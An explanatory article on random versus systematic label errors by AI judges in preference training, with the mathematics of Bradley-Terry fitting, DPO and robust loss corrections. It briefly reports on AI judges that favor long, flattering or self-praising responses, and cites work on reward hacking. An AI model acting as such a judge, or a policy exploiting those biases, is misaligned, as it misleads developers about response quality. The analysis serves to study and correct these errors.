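# Random and systematic errors by AI labelers in preference training

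## What separates a random error from a systematic one in preference labels?

Preference training is a late stage in making a language model, in which the model learns from comparisons between responses. Each comparison, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt, two responses, and a mark on the one judged better. In the original method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), paid human raters supplied the marks. In much current training, a second language model, called the AI labeler or judge, supplies them instead. Both human and AI labelers make random errors, which fall on pairs more or less by chance. They also make systematic errors, which follow a property of the responses, such as length or a flattering tone, so that most of the wrong marks are wrong in the same direction.

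Cost explains much of the move to AI labelers. In *Lecture 7* of a course on RLHF, Lambert puts human preference data at $1 to $10 or more per prompt and feedback from a model such as GPT-4o at under a cent. He says AI feedback became the default after some early debate about whether it worked. He also repeats a rule of thumb from that debate, that human labels are high-noise and low-bias while AI labels are low-noise and high-bias. The rule is folklore rather than a measured result, and it does not define "noise" or "bias" for a label on a pair of responses.

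### How an AI labeler marks a pair

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), a Google study that compared training on AI labels with training on human ones, describes a typical procedure. The labeler receives instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, then a text with two candidate responses, and finally a prompt to choose the better one. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), so the researchers took the probabilities of "1" and "2", which stand for the two responses, and rescaled them to sum to one. This gives a soft label, such as 0.6 for one response and 0.4 for the other. The order of the responses can affect the label, especially with small labelers, so the researchers ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

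Other pipelines collect scores first and build the pairs afterwards. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that generated several responses to each prompt and used the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to rate most of them from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, on criteria such as correctness, depth and relevance. The highest-scoring response became the "chosen" one and the lowest-scoring the "rejected" one. To limit length bias, the developers then discarded every pair in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. This filter makes sense only if they expected some of the judge's errors to depend on length.

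In a preference label, "chosen" means better than the other response. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a book on RLHF, that both responses to a prompt may be correct, or both wrong, and the pair can still be useful. A label is therefore wrong when it marks the worse response as chosen, whatever the absolute quality of the two.

### From labels to a trained policy

Turning marks into training takes an assumption about how quality produces preferences. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

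P(y beats y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y and y′ are the responses, r is a quality score, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. The chance that one response wins depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Comparisons can therefore reveal differences in reward but never its absolute level, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians.

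Nobody observes r directly, so developers fit a reward model, a neural network that gives each response a score. With y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one, the fit minimizes

L(r) = −E[ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) ]

where E is the average over the dataset. The loss falls as the chosen response scores further above the rejected one, whether or not the mark was right. Liu and colleagues show that if the reward is a weighted sum of features of the response, this fit becomes an ordinary logistic regression on the differences in those features.

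Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy, which is the language model under training, seen as a probability distribution π over responses. The objective to maximize is

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the reference policy, the model as it stood before preference training. The KL term (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one, and the KL weight β sets the price of moving. Without that price the policy could drift into territory where the reward model's scores mean little. The objective has an exact solution:

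π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy is the old one, reweighted in favor of high-scoring responses; Z(x) only makes the probabilities sum to one. A smaller weight β means stronger optimization. If two responses were equally likely before training and their rewards differ by 1, the higher-scoring one becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.1. The reweighting applies to whatever the reward model has learned, including its errors.

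Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same target without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved the last formula for the reward. It equals β · log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone, and that term cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another. Substituting into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

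L(π) = −E[ log σ( β log(π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)) ) ]

so that training raises the probability of the chosen response, relative to the reference policy, against that of the rejected one. With hard labels, a mark enters either method at a single point: it decides which response is y⁺ and which is y⁻. A wrong label swaps them.

### Three kinds of wrong label

Let N(x, y, y′) be the probability that the labeler reverses the true preference on a given pair. If p is the probability that a faultless labeler would mark y, then the actual labeler marks y with probability

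(1 − N) · p + N · (1 − p)

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula for language-model data and describes it as two stages, in which a label is generated from the true preference and then may be flipped. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) uses it for simulated robots that learn from comparisons of their movements. Depending on the study, p is either a Bradley-Terry probability or, where one response counts as better outright, 1 or 0. The error rate is the average of N over all pairs.

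In a **random flip**, N is the same for every pair. A labeler with N = 0.2 reverses one label in five, whether one response is clearly better or the two are nearly tied. Much of the earlier work on noisy preferences assumes a constant N, mostly because it is easy to analyze. Xu and colleagues call this assumption "ungrounded" for real annotation, which seems right because some pairs are harder than others for both human and AI labelers.

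A **pair-dependent error** is one where N varies from pair to pair but favors no particular feature. Close calls are the standard example. In one test, Li and colleagues flip the labels of the pairs that the reward model scores as closest to a tie. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) applies a similar idea to labels that compare the strengths of two preferences, flipping more of them when the strengths are similar. The flip model of Xu and colleagues is broader. Its inputs include the average length of the two responses and the absolute difference between their lengths, on the grounds that long texts tire human annotators. Neither quantity changes when the two responses are swapped, so the model can represent a higher error rate on long pairs but not a tendency for the longer response to win more often than it should.

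A **systematic error** favors responses with a given feature beyond what the feature adds to quality. A labeler that correctly prefers a longer response because it is more complete has made no error. For length, let N₁ be the average flip probability over pairs where the longer response is truly worse, and N₂ the average over pairs where it is truly better. If N₁ exceeds N₂, the errors favor length.

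Under this definition, whether errors are systematic depends on which comparisons the labeler gets wrong, not on what causes the errors. A labeler whose only fault is getting close calls wrong will still produce a systematic error toward longer responses if the longer response happens to be the worse one in most of the dataset's close calls.

Errors can be independent of one another and still be systematic if they tend in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes this point about human raters whose judgment may shift under stress. If a fraction f of the labels come from stressed raters, and stress changes the probability of preferring some type of response by δ, the overall preference probability goes from p₀ to p₀ + fδ. With the paper's illustrative values of f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, the shift is 3 percentage points. Independent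 errors centered on zero average out over many labels, but the shift fδ remains even if no rater's mistakes are connected with another's. Whether stress has this effect on real preference data is still a hypothesis, but the arithmetic holds for any labeler with a persistent bias.

### The same distinction in scores

Many judges produce scores instead of choices, and for these Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write

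judge score = true reward + bias term + noise

The bias term depends on features of the response. Wang and colleagues study four of these features: particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and certain output formats.

We can get the flip probability from this formula by subtracting one response's score from the other's. The judge picks the wrong response when the difference in bias plus the difference in noise outweighs the true difference in quality. Without bias, the noise alone must outweigh the quality gap, which happens often when the responses are close in quality and rarely when one is clearly better. The flip rate therefore varies from pair to pair, whereas the simplest theory assumes it is constant. (If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the judge's choices match the Bradley-Terry formula exactly.) A constant flip rate would have to come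 from something else, such as a fault in the software that records the labels.

Now suppose the labeler has no noise but adds half a point to the longer response's score. A long response worth 6.8 then beats a short one worth 7.2, but a long response worth 6.0 still loses to it. Every error favors a longer response that is worse by less than the bonus. If both responses are equally long, the bonus has no effect. For this reason, the length filter in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* removes the pairs in which a length bonus would differ most between the two responses.

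A regular habit in an AI judge need not cause a systematic error in the labels. Position bias, the tendency to prefer whichever response comes first, is an example. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) groups it with length bias among the "predictable and structured" failings of AI judges. That is a fair description of the judge, but the effect on the labels depends on how the pipeline orders the responses. If it shuffles them, position is unrelated to content, and the undeserved wins go to long and short responses alike, mostly on close calls. If it always lists one model's responses first, the same habit favors every trait in which that model differs from its rival.

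### What authors mean by "systematic"

The literature has no settled vocabulary for these errors, and the differences can reverse the apparent meaning of a result. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use "systematic" for a shift in a particular direction. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses it more loosely, for errors that AI judges make through hallucination or lack of ability, whether or not those errors favor a particular kind of response. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a paper on reward models that learn from graded labels, includes "systematic shift noise" among its artificial corruptions. This noise barely affected performance, while random noise visibly reduced it. A reader who mistook "systematic" there for "biased toward long or flattering responses" would conclude that such bias is harmless.

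"Instance-dependent" usually means only that the flip probability varies from one comparison to another. Pan and colleagues use it for the extra disagreement that complex or ambiguous prompts cause, but they also cite judges that favor verbose but incorrect answers, which is a bias toward a feature. "Feature-dependent" is no more specific. Li and colleagues apply it to errors that depend on how similar two robot movements are, how close the choice is, the size of certain movement features, or the judgments of a language model. They assume that N stays the same when the two items are swapped, but a labeler can meet this condition and still favor a feature. For example, a labeler that errs only when the longer response is worse meets it, because swapping the responses doesn't change which one is longer or which one is worse.

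From here on, a "random flip" is an error that is equally likely on every pair. The probability of a "pair-dependent error" varies between pairs without favoring any feature, and the probability of a "systematic error" varies in a way that favors a feature. These terms apply even where the original papers use different ones.

### Two labelers with the same error rate

Suppose two labelers judge the same 1,000 preference pairs. The longer response is truly better in half of the pairs and worse in the other half, so length doesn't predict quality. Labeler A mislabels a random 20% of all pairs. Labeler B mislabels 40% of the pairs in which the longer response is worse, and none of the others.

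| | Errors where longer is better (500 pairs) | Errors where longer is worse (500 pairs) | Error rate | Labels won by the longer response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faultless labeler | 0 | 0 | 0% | 500 (50%) |
| Labeler A | 100 | 100 | 20% | 500 (50%) |
| Labeler B | 0 | 200 | 20% | 700 (70%) |

A's errors cancel out with respect to length, because 100 wrongly favor the shorter response and 100 wrongly favor the longer one. All 200 of B's errors favor the longer response. A's dataset is therefore a noisy record of quality, while B's also contains a preference for length that the policy can learn in training.

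With equal halves, the error rate in this example is (N₁ + N₂)/2, and the longer response wins a share of 1/2 + (N₁ − N₂)/2. The error rate determines the sum of the two flip probabilities but not their difference. An error rate of 20% is therefore compatible with any share from 30%, where the errors all favor short responses, to 70%, where they all favor long ones. A share of exactly 50% doesn't prove that the flips are random either. If close calls made up half of each group, a labeler that reversed 40% of them and no clear ones would match A in both of the last two columns.

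An error rate alone does not show whether errors are random or systematic. Yet studies of AI labelers commonly report this figure, usually as agreement with human raters. Lee and colleagues define AI labeler alignment as the share of pairs on which the AI and the human prefer the same response. If the true preferences replaced the human ones, A and B would both score 80%.

Counting how often longer responses win also can't show whether a labeler's errors are random or systematic. In real data, longer responses may be better in 70% of pairs, in which case a labeler that makes no errors will choose them as often as B does. Distinguishing the two kinds of error requires a sample of pairs with trustworthy labels and separate error rates for pairs where the longer response is better and pairs where the shorter one is. Those rates are 20% and 20% for A, and 0% and 40% for B. Trustworthy labels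 are hard to get because human raters have biases too. Lambert lists verbosity, formatting habits and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) among the biases of human preference data. If the human raters share the AI labeler's preference for longer responses, its systematic errors will be counted as agreement with the human labels.

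## Why does fitting a Bradley-Terry model tolerate random flips?

Labeler A in the example above reverses one label in five, whatever the two responses contain. To see what this does to training, make the flip probability N in the formula for the labeler's marks a constant, e. With p still the chance that a faultless labeler would mark response y, the actual labeler marks it with probability

p′ = (1 − e) · p + e · (1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e) · p

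Subtracting one half from both sides gives

p′ − 1/2 = (1 − 2e) · (p − 1/2)

As long as e is below one half, 1 − 2e is positive, so p′ lies on the same side of one half as p. The better response still wins most of its comparisons, but by a smaller majority. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) starts its analysis of noisy preference training from the same formula.

### What flips do to the scores

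The Bradley-Terry model converts a probability into a score gap through the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which is the inverse of the sigmoid. With e = 0.2 the conversion gives:

| True probability p | Observed probability p′ | True score gap | Gap implied by the labels | Share of the gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 59% |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 2.20 | 1.05 | 48% |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 4.60 | 1.35 | 29% |

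Large gaps shrink more than small ones. Even when the true preference is very clear, the labels agree with it at most 80% of the time, so the implied gap can't exceed log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Some privacy schemes add label noise on purpose, which creates the same kind of ceiling. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (2023) analyzes one called randomized response, which flips labels at random so that nobody can be sure what a given rater chose.

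Other kinds of noise shrink the gaps evenly. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates a labeler with a "temperature" that divides every score gap before the labeler chooses. Doubling the temperature halves all the gaps, so a pair that the labeler got right 90% of the time drops to 75%. Halving every gap only changes the units of the score, while random flips also distort the score by shrinking the gaps unevenly.

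Suppose response A beats B with probability 0.9, and B beats C with probability 0.9. The true score gaps are each 2.20, so A is 4.39 above C. After 20% of the labels are flipped, they imply gaps of 1.05 for each of the first two pairs but only 1.34 between A and C, and no three scores can produce all three gaps. In general, the model has too few parameters to match every pair probability. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) points out that n items have n(n − 1)/2 pair probabilities, while the model has only n − 1 free score differences, so ten responses have 45 probabilities and 9 free differences.

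Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that Bradley-Terry training then finds the closest fit, measured by KL divergence averaged over the compared pairs. In the three-response example, with equal numbers of each comparison, the closest fit scores A 0.82 above B and B 0.82 above C. It understates how often A beats B (69% instead of 74%) and overstates how often A beats C (84% instead of 79%), but it still ranks the three responses in the right order.

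*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that, with unlimited data and all pairs equally represented, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their average win rate, a rule known in voting theory as the Borda count. If every label has the same probability e of being flipped, a win rate of w becomes e + (1 − 2e)w. This increases with w as long as e is below one half, so the flips don't change the ranking.

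If some pairs are compared more often than others, purely random flips can reverse the order of two responses, even with unlimited labels. Suppose response A is truly 5 points above response M, B is 2 points above D, and D is 2 points above M. B is then 4 points above M, so A is better than B. If the dataset contains only the comparisons A–M, B–D and D–M, the fit exactly reproduces the gap implied by each pair's labels. Flipping 20% of the labels at random shrinks the gap of 5 to 1.36 and each gap of 2 to 0.99. This puts B 1.97 points above M and therefore ahead of A, though no labeler compared A and B directly. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) likewise notes that the Borda and Bradley-Terry rankings can differ when some pairs are missing.

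In language-model preference data, many pairs of responses are never compared. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) observe in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that labelers typically compare a given response with just one other. The reward model must infer the remaining order from features that responses share, and the Borda theorem does not cover that step.

### The cost in labels

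Even where the order survives in principle, finding it takes more data. Over n labels on the same pair, the observed share of wins fluctuates around p′ with a standard error of √(p′(1 − p′)/n). For a close call this is about 1/(2√n) with or without flips, while the distance from one half has shrunk by a factor of 1 − 2e. To keep the same ratio of signal to fluctuation, n must grow by

1 / (1 − 2e)²

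Random flips multiply the number of labels needed by about 1.6 at a 10% flip rate, 2.8 at 20%, 6.3 at 30% and 25 at 40%. For a pair with p = 0.6, it takes about 96 clean labels to put the observed share two standard errors above one half. It takes about 274 labels at a 20% flip rate and about 2,500 at 40%. Nobody collects that many labels on one pair, but the same averaging happens across pairs whose responses share features.

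The factor also appears in formal analyses of training. Chowdhury and colleagues bound the error of a policy trained with a corrected DPO loss by a multiple of √(d/n)/(1 − 2e), where d is the number of policy parameters and n the number of preference pairs, so n must grow as 1/(1 − 2e)² to keep the bound fixed. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) finds that the number of samples must grow at least this fast for ordinary DPO and several related losses. It assumes a simplified setting in which the model's internal representations of the examples cluster around two directions, one for each preference, and training stops after a limited number of steps. When the clusters are tight and well separated, the policy's error rate on new pairs stays near zero until e is close to one half, then rises roughly linearly toward 50%. With more samples,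 the rise begins at a higher e.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a test that is consistent with this tolerance, although its noise came from the Bradley-Terry model rather than from flips at a constant rate. Noise changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels, but the scaling trend from the clean data persisted, with a slightly looser fit. The paper's theory predicts the trend for noisy labels only at larger numbers of comparisons.

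### Why the trained policy is more cautious

The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the KL weight, so only the ratio r/β matters. Halving every reward has the same effect as doubling β. Noise that shrinks all rewards by the same factor, as a higher temperature does, is therefore equivalent to a larger KL weight. The policy still moves in the right direction but stays closer to the reference policy.

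For random flips the equivalence is only approximate, because they shrink the gaps unevenly. If the fit reproduced the gaps in the table, a policy trained at β = 0.1 would behave as if β were about 0.17 on close calls and about 0.21 on pairs with p = 0.9. If two responses with p = 0.6 were equally likely before training, then at β = 0.1 clean labels make the better one about 58 times as likely as the other, and labels with 20% flipped make it about 11 times as likely. Either policy nearly always produces the better response. A developer could lower β to compensate, but no single value restores all the gaps, and a lower β also magnifies any remaining errors in the fitted scores.

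### When the right order is enough

In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call a learned reward rank-preserving if, whenever one response has a higher true reward than another, it also has a higher learned reward. They prove that the optimal policy for any rank-preserving reward has a higher expected true reward than the reference policy. The proof assumes a finite set of responses, at least two of which differ in true reward, and a reference policy that gives every response some probability. The result holds because reweighting by exp(r/β) moves probability from truly worse responses to truly better ones, however small the shift. It doesn't guarantee a large improvement, since a reward can be rank-preserving even when the differences between its values are close to zero.

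Another theorem in the same paper gives conditions under which training yields such a reward. It covers a broad class of losses, including the logistic loss used in Bradley-Terry training and the noise-resistant losses the paper proposes. It assumes that the better response in every pair wins more than half the time, that every pair has some chance of appearing in the data, and that training finds an exact minimizer of the loss with unlimited data. The first two assumptions still hold under random flips if the flip rate is below one half.

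This argument has a gap, however, because the proof assumes the fitted reward has the correct sign on every pair, as it would if training could fit each pair separately. A reward model assigns one score per response, so it can't fit pairs that share a response separately. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry fit can misorder responses even when the majority is right on every pair. The theorem still holds when one set of scores can match the preferences, as with clean Bradley-Terry data. For the logistic loss on flipped labels, the order of the fitted scores depends on which pairs the dataset contains, as the example with M and D showed.

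Sun and colleagues set a similar goal, which they call order consistency: the learned reward should be an increasing function of the true one, even across responses to different prompts. They have in mind uses such as best-of-N sampling, in which a developer generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. There, any reward that ranks the responses correctly leads to the same choice as the true reward, so shrinkage does no harm. With a KL penalty, though, the size of the reward gaps still determines how far the policy moves.

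The proof assumes that the labeler's accuracy rises with the true reward gap and never falls below one half, which is more realistic than a constant flip rate. Under this assumption, a model that agrees closely enough with the noisy labels must also agree with the true order on most pairs. The bound needs an error term below 0.15, so the model must agree with the labels on more than 85% of pairs. With 20% random flips, even a perfect model agrees with only 80% of fresh labels, so the bound does not apply. Order consistency is a sensible target, but this proof establishes it only for fairly clean labels.

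### Where the tolerance ends

This tolerance depends on having enough correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones. But a large network can memorize individual labels instead. If a pair has only one label, the loss −log σ(gap) keeps falling as the score gap grows in favor of the response labeled better, and no opposing label on that pair makes a larger gap increase the loss. After many passes over the data, the network may have memorized the flipped labels one by one.

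Nishimori and colleagues trained a small image network for 100 passes over 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, with the larger digit usually preferred, and tested whether it scored the larger digit higher. With the logistic loss, accuracy fell from 89.8% without flips to 80.8% at a 10% flip rate and 58.3% at 40%. A shortage of data cannot easily explain the drop at 10%, because by the 1/(1 − 2e)² rule, 10,000 labels with 10% flips carry about as much information as 6,400 clean ones. One of the paper's alternative losses, which limits the penalty on any single pair, reached 89.9% on the data with 10% flips. The more likely cause is that the network memorized flipped labels. The risk of memorization is also a reason why Im and Li's guarantee applies to training that stops early.

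A model with too little flexibility can also fail. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) cites a 2008 result by Long and Servedio that applies when the score is a weighted sum of features and the loss is convex, as the logistic loss is. In that case, random flips can make a classifier about as inaccurate as guessing on certain datasets. The penalty for a flipped label grows with the score gap between the two responses, so a few flipped labels on clear-cut pairs can change the weights a lot.

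When the flip rate e is near 0.5, the labels carry little information about the true preferences. A flip rate of 45% multiplies the number of labels required by 100, and a rate of 49% multiplies it by 2,500. At exactly 50%, p′ is 0.5 for every pair, so no amount of data helps. Above 50%, the model learns the reverse order. When *Beyond Binary Preferences* made all the training labels random, the reward model scored 0.532 on a benchmark where chance is 0.5.

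When the error rate varies by pair, the same formula applies to each pair, with that pair's flip rate N in place of e. If N is below one half on every pair, the errors don't change which response in each pair is more likely to be preferred. Menon and colleagues prove that a classifier's excess error on the true labels is then at most 1/(1 − 2N_max) times its excess error on the noisy ones, where N_max is the highest flip rate on any example. Their guarantee assumes a model free to give any answer on any example, and a model that assigns each response a single score is not.

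Suppose three answers to one prompt are truly ranked A, B, C, and a labeler that made no errors would always pick the better answer. A is highly technical, and the AI labeler judges it poorly, flipping 45% of its comparisons with B and 40% of those with C, but only 5% of the comparisons between B and C. A then beats B 55% of the time and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. The better answer still wins most comparisons in each pair. Yet the average win rates are 57.5% for A, 70% for B and 22.5% for C, so a Bradley-Terry model fit to equal numbers of the three comparisons ranks B first. These errors don't necessarily favor or penalize technical answers overall, because the same difficulty would raise a technical answer's score on a prompt where it is the worst.

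Errors concentrated on close calls are less dangerous. If the flip rate depends only on the true score gap and falls as the gap widens, a better response does at least as well as a worse one against every opponent, so the ranking by average win rate stays correct when the dataset covers all pairs equally. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a related result for judges that score responses with random noise. The ranking stays correct if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every response. The problem in the example arises because one answer is harder to judge than the others.

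Im and Li expect their guarantee to extend to flip rates that vary from pair to pair, with the average rate in place of e. That can hold only if the variation is unrelated to what the responses contain. Labelers A and B in the earlier example both have an average flip rate of 20%, but B's errors all favor the longer response.

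## What do label smoothing and robust DPO losses correct?

Random label flips damage preference training by shrinking the reward gaps that the labels imply and by giving a large network wrong labels to memorize. Since 2023, researchers have proposed several modified DPO losses to limit one or both kinds of damage. Each loss assumes something about which labels are wrong, and none of these assumptions holds for a labeler that favors long responses.

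Comparing the losses takes only one number per pair, z, which is the quantity inside the sigmoid of the DPO loss. It equals the reward that the policy implies for the response labeled better, minus the reward it implies for the other response. Ordinary DPO minimizes the average of ℓ(z) = −log σ(z). If the label were flipped, the loss would be ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z.

### Label smoothing

Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's authors, proposed conservative DPO in a 2023 note. It assumes that every label has the same probability e of being wrong. As Chowdhury and colleagues describe it, the loss mixes the losses for the two possible labels:

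(1 − e) · ℓ(z) + e · ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + e · z

This is a form of label smoothing, an older remedy for overfitting. Ordinary DPO sets no limit on the gap for a pair with a single label, but the extra term e · z penalizes large gaps. The loss on the pair is now lowest where σ(z) = 1 − e, which is a gap of 1.39 when e = 0.2, and the gradient shrinks any larger gap. A network can still memorize a flipped label, but only up to that gap.

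The drawback appears when many labels bear on the same comparison. Take the earlier case in which 20% random flips lower a response's share of wins from 90% to 74%, and the gap under ordinary DPO from 2.20 to 1.05. If p′ is the observed share of wins, label smoothing settles where

σ(z) = e + (1 − 2e) · p′

which here is 0.644, a gap of only 0.59. This is the same formula that describes the flips themselves, so smoothing shrinks the gap a second time. It protects against memorization and makes the shrinkage worse.

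### Robust DPO

Chowdhury and colleagues introduced robust DPO in 2024 to undo the shrinkage. They change one sign and rescale:

[(1 − e) · ℓ(z) − e · ℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2e) = ℓ(z) − (e / (1 − 2e)) · z

Their central lemma is that the average of this loss over random flips equals the ordinary DPO loss on the correct label. To prove this, let z be the gap in favor of the truly preferred response. With probability 1 − e the label is right, and the numerator is (1 − e) · ℓ(z) − e · ℓ(−z). With probability e the label is wrong, and the numerator is (1 − e) · ℓ(−z) − e · ℓ(z). In the weighted average, the ℓ(−z) terms cancel and ℓ(z) is multiplied by (1 − e)² − e² = 1 − 2e, which cancels the denominator.

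With many labels on a comparison, the minimum lies where

σ(z) = (p′ − e) / (1 − 2e)

In the example above this gives (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.9, the true probability.

The gradients show how the two losses differ during training. Every step raises the log-probability of the marked response and lowers that of the other, multiplied by a weight:

| Loss | Weight on each pair | Weight at z = 0, e = 0.2 |
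|---|---|---|
| DPO | σ(−z) | 0.50 |
| Label smoothing | σ(−z) − e | 0.30 |
| Robust DPO | σ(−z) + e/(1 − 2e) | 0.83 |

Robust DPO therefore takes larger steps on every label, including the flipped ones. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the steps still go in the right direction on average because fewer than half of the labels are wrong.

That argument applies to averages and does not rule out memorization. On a pair with one label, the robust loss falls without limit as z grows, because the subtracted term keeps growing. The weight never drops below e/(1 − 2e), even when the model fully agrees with the label. The correction also adds variance. For a pair with gap z, random flips give the loss a standard deviation of |z| · √(e(1 − e))/(1 − 2e), which is 0.67|z| at a 20% flip rate and 2.4|z| at 40%.

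The paper's error bound, of order √(d/n)/(1 − 2e), limits the distance between the learned parameters and the best ones. It applies to policies whose log-probabilities are linear in a set of features, and its full form also divides by β and by the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the gaps that the policies can produce. If the initial model's responses vary enough in every feature, the shortfall in expected reward has a bound of the same order. For neural networks, the bound has an additional term that does not vanish as n grows. The method also requires a value for e, which developers would have to choose by cross-validation (testing several values on held-out labels).

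### The first experiments

For a controlled test, Chowdhury and colleagues took the first 20 tokens of movie reviews from the IMDb website and had a fine-tuned GPT-2 Large write four continuations of each. A separate sentiment classifier served as the true reward. They kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, trained on 10,000 of them, and reversed labels at random with probability 0.4. They tried each correction both in DPO and in a reward model followed by reinforcement learning with PPO (proximal policy optimization). The average sentiment scores of the resulting reviews were:

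| Labels and loss | DPO | Reward model and PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, ordinary loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% flipped, ordinary loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 40% flipped, label smoothing | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 40% flipped, robust loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The formulas above predict the order in the DPO column. The classifier's scores decided every label, so the better review won every comparison before the flips and 60% of them afterward. That share implies a gap of 0.41 under ordinary DPO and 0.08 under label smoothing. Robust DPO's loss has no minimum at any finite gap, so training keeps widening the gap. Label smoothing did help the reward model, perhaps because overfitting mattered more there, but the experiment doesn't isolate the reason.

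The researchers also trained on Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset of human preferences without adding noise. They tried flip rates from 0.1 to 0.4, and 0.1 gave the best accuracy on held-out labels. With Llama-2-7B as the policy and GPT-4 as the judge, DPO raised the initial model's win rate against the dataset's chosen responses by 46%, label smoothing by 39% and robust DPO by 51%. The methods ranked in the same order with a smaller GPT-2 policy and a Llama model as judge.

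This result is weaker evidence about errors than the IMDb one, because nobody knows which human labels were wrong. The held-out labels also come from the same source as the training labels. If that source favors long responses, a model that learns this bias scores better on held-out pairs, and cross-validation will not reveal the error. An AI judge with the same bias will also rate the model as improved.

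Later comparisons have been less favorable to robust DPO. Nishimori and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 pairs and gave robust DPO the true flip rate. With 40% of the labels flipped, its win rate on the helpful-harmless data was 79.7%, against 79.6% for ordinary DPO. On UltraFeedback, a dataset whose preferences come from GPT-4's ratings, the win rates were 55.2% and 55.5%. The comparison is flawed, though, because the paper's appendix prints the robust DPO loss with a plus sign where the original has a minus, which would make it a rescaled form of label smoothing. The appendix also prints label smoothing with its two weights exchanged. With no noise, that version would train the model to prefer the rejected responses, yet the reported win rate was 84.3%, so at least one of the formulas is probably a misprint. It is unclear whether the code contained the correct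 robust loss.

### Symmetric losses

Nishimori and colleagues proposed a different remedy in 2025, which does not require knowing e. A loss is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals a constant K for every z. One example is the sigmoid loss, ℓ(z) = σ(−z). Another is the ramp loss, which falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 as z goes from −1 to 1 and is flat elsewhere. With a symmetric loss, the average over random flips is

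(1 − e) · ℓ(z) + e · ℓ(−z) = (1 − 2e) · ℓ(z) + e · K

Label flips multiply the clean loss by a positive number and add a constant, so any reward function that minimizes the noisy loss also minimizes the clean one. This holds even for a model with limited flexibility, where minimizing the ordinary logistic loss on noisy labels can select the wrong reward function.

These losses also reduce memorization. Ordinary DPO gives a label the most weight when the model strongly disagrees with it. By contrast, the gradient of the sigmoid loss is σ(z) · σ(−z), which is largest at z = 0 and close to zero when the model strongly agrees or disagrees with the label. A label that contradicts a well-established preference therefore has little effect, whether the label is flipped or correctly contradicts a mistake.

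However, a symmetric loss does not recover the size of the preference. The expected sigmoid loss keeps falling as the reward gap widens in favor of the majority's choice, so no finite gap minimizes it, whether that response wins 51% or 99% of its comparisons. In practice, the length of training and the limits of the model keep the gaps finite. The rewards may be in the right order, but their sizes no longer correspond to probabilities.

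In the paper's test on pairs of handwritten digits, the logistic loss reached 58.3% accuracy at a 40% flip rate, compared with 70.8% for the ramp loss and 68.8% for the sigmoid loss. For the Llama model at the same flip rate, the sigmoid loss raised the win rate over ordinary DPO from 79.6% to 82.1% on the helpful-harmless data and from 55.5% to 60.7% on UltraFeedback. Some of that advantage is unrelated to the added flips, because the sigmoid loss was already ahead by 1.3 and 3.0 points when the researchers had flipped no labels. The original labels may contain errors, or the loss may suit the task.

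### Hedging against the worst case

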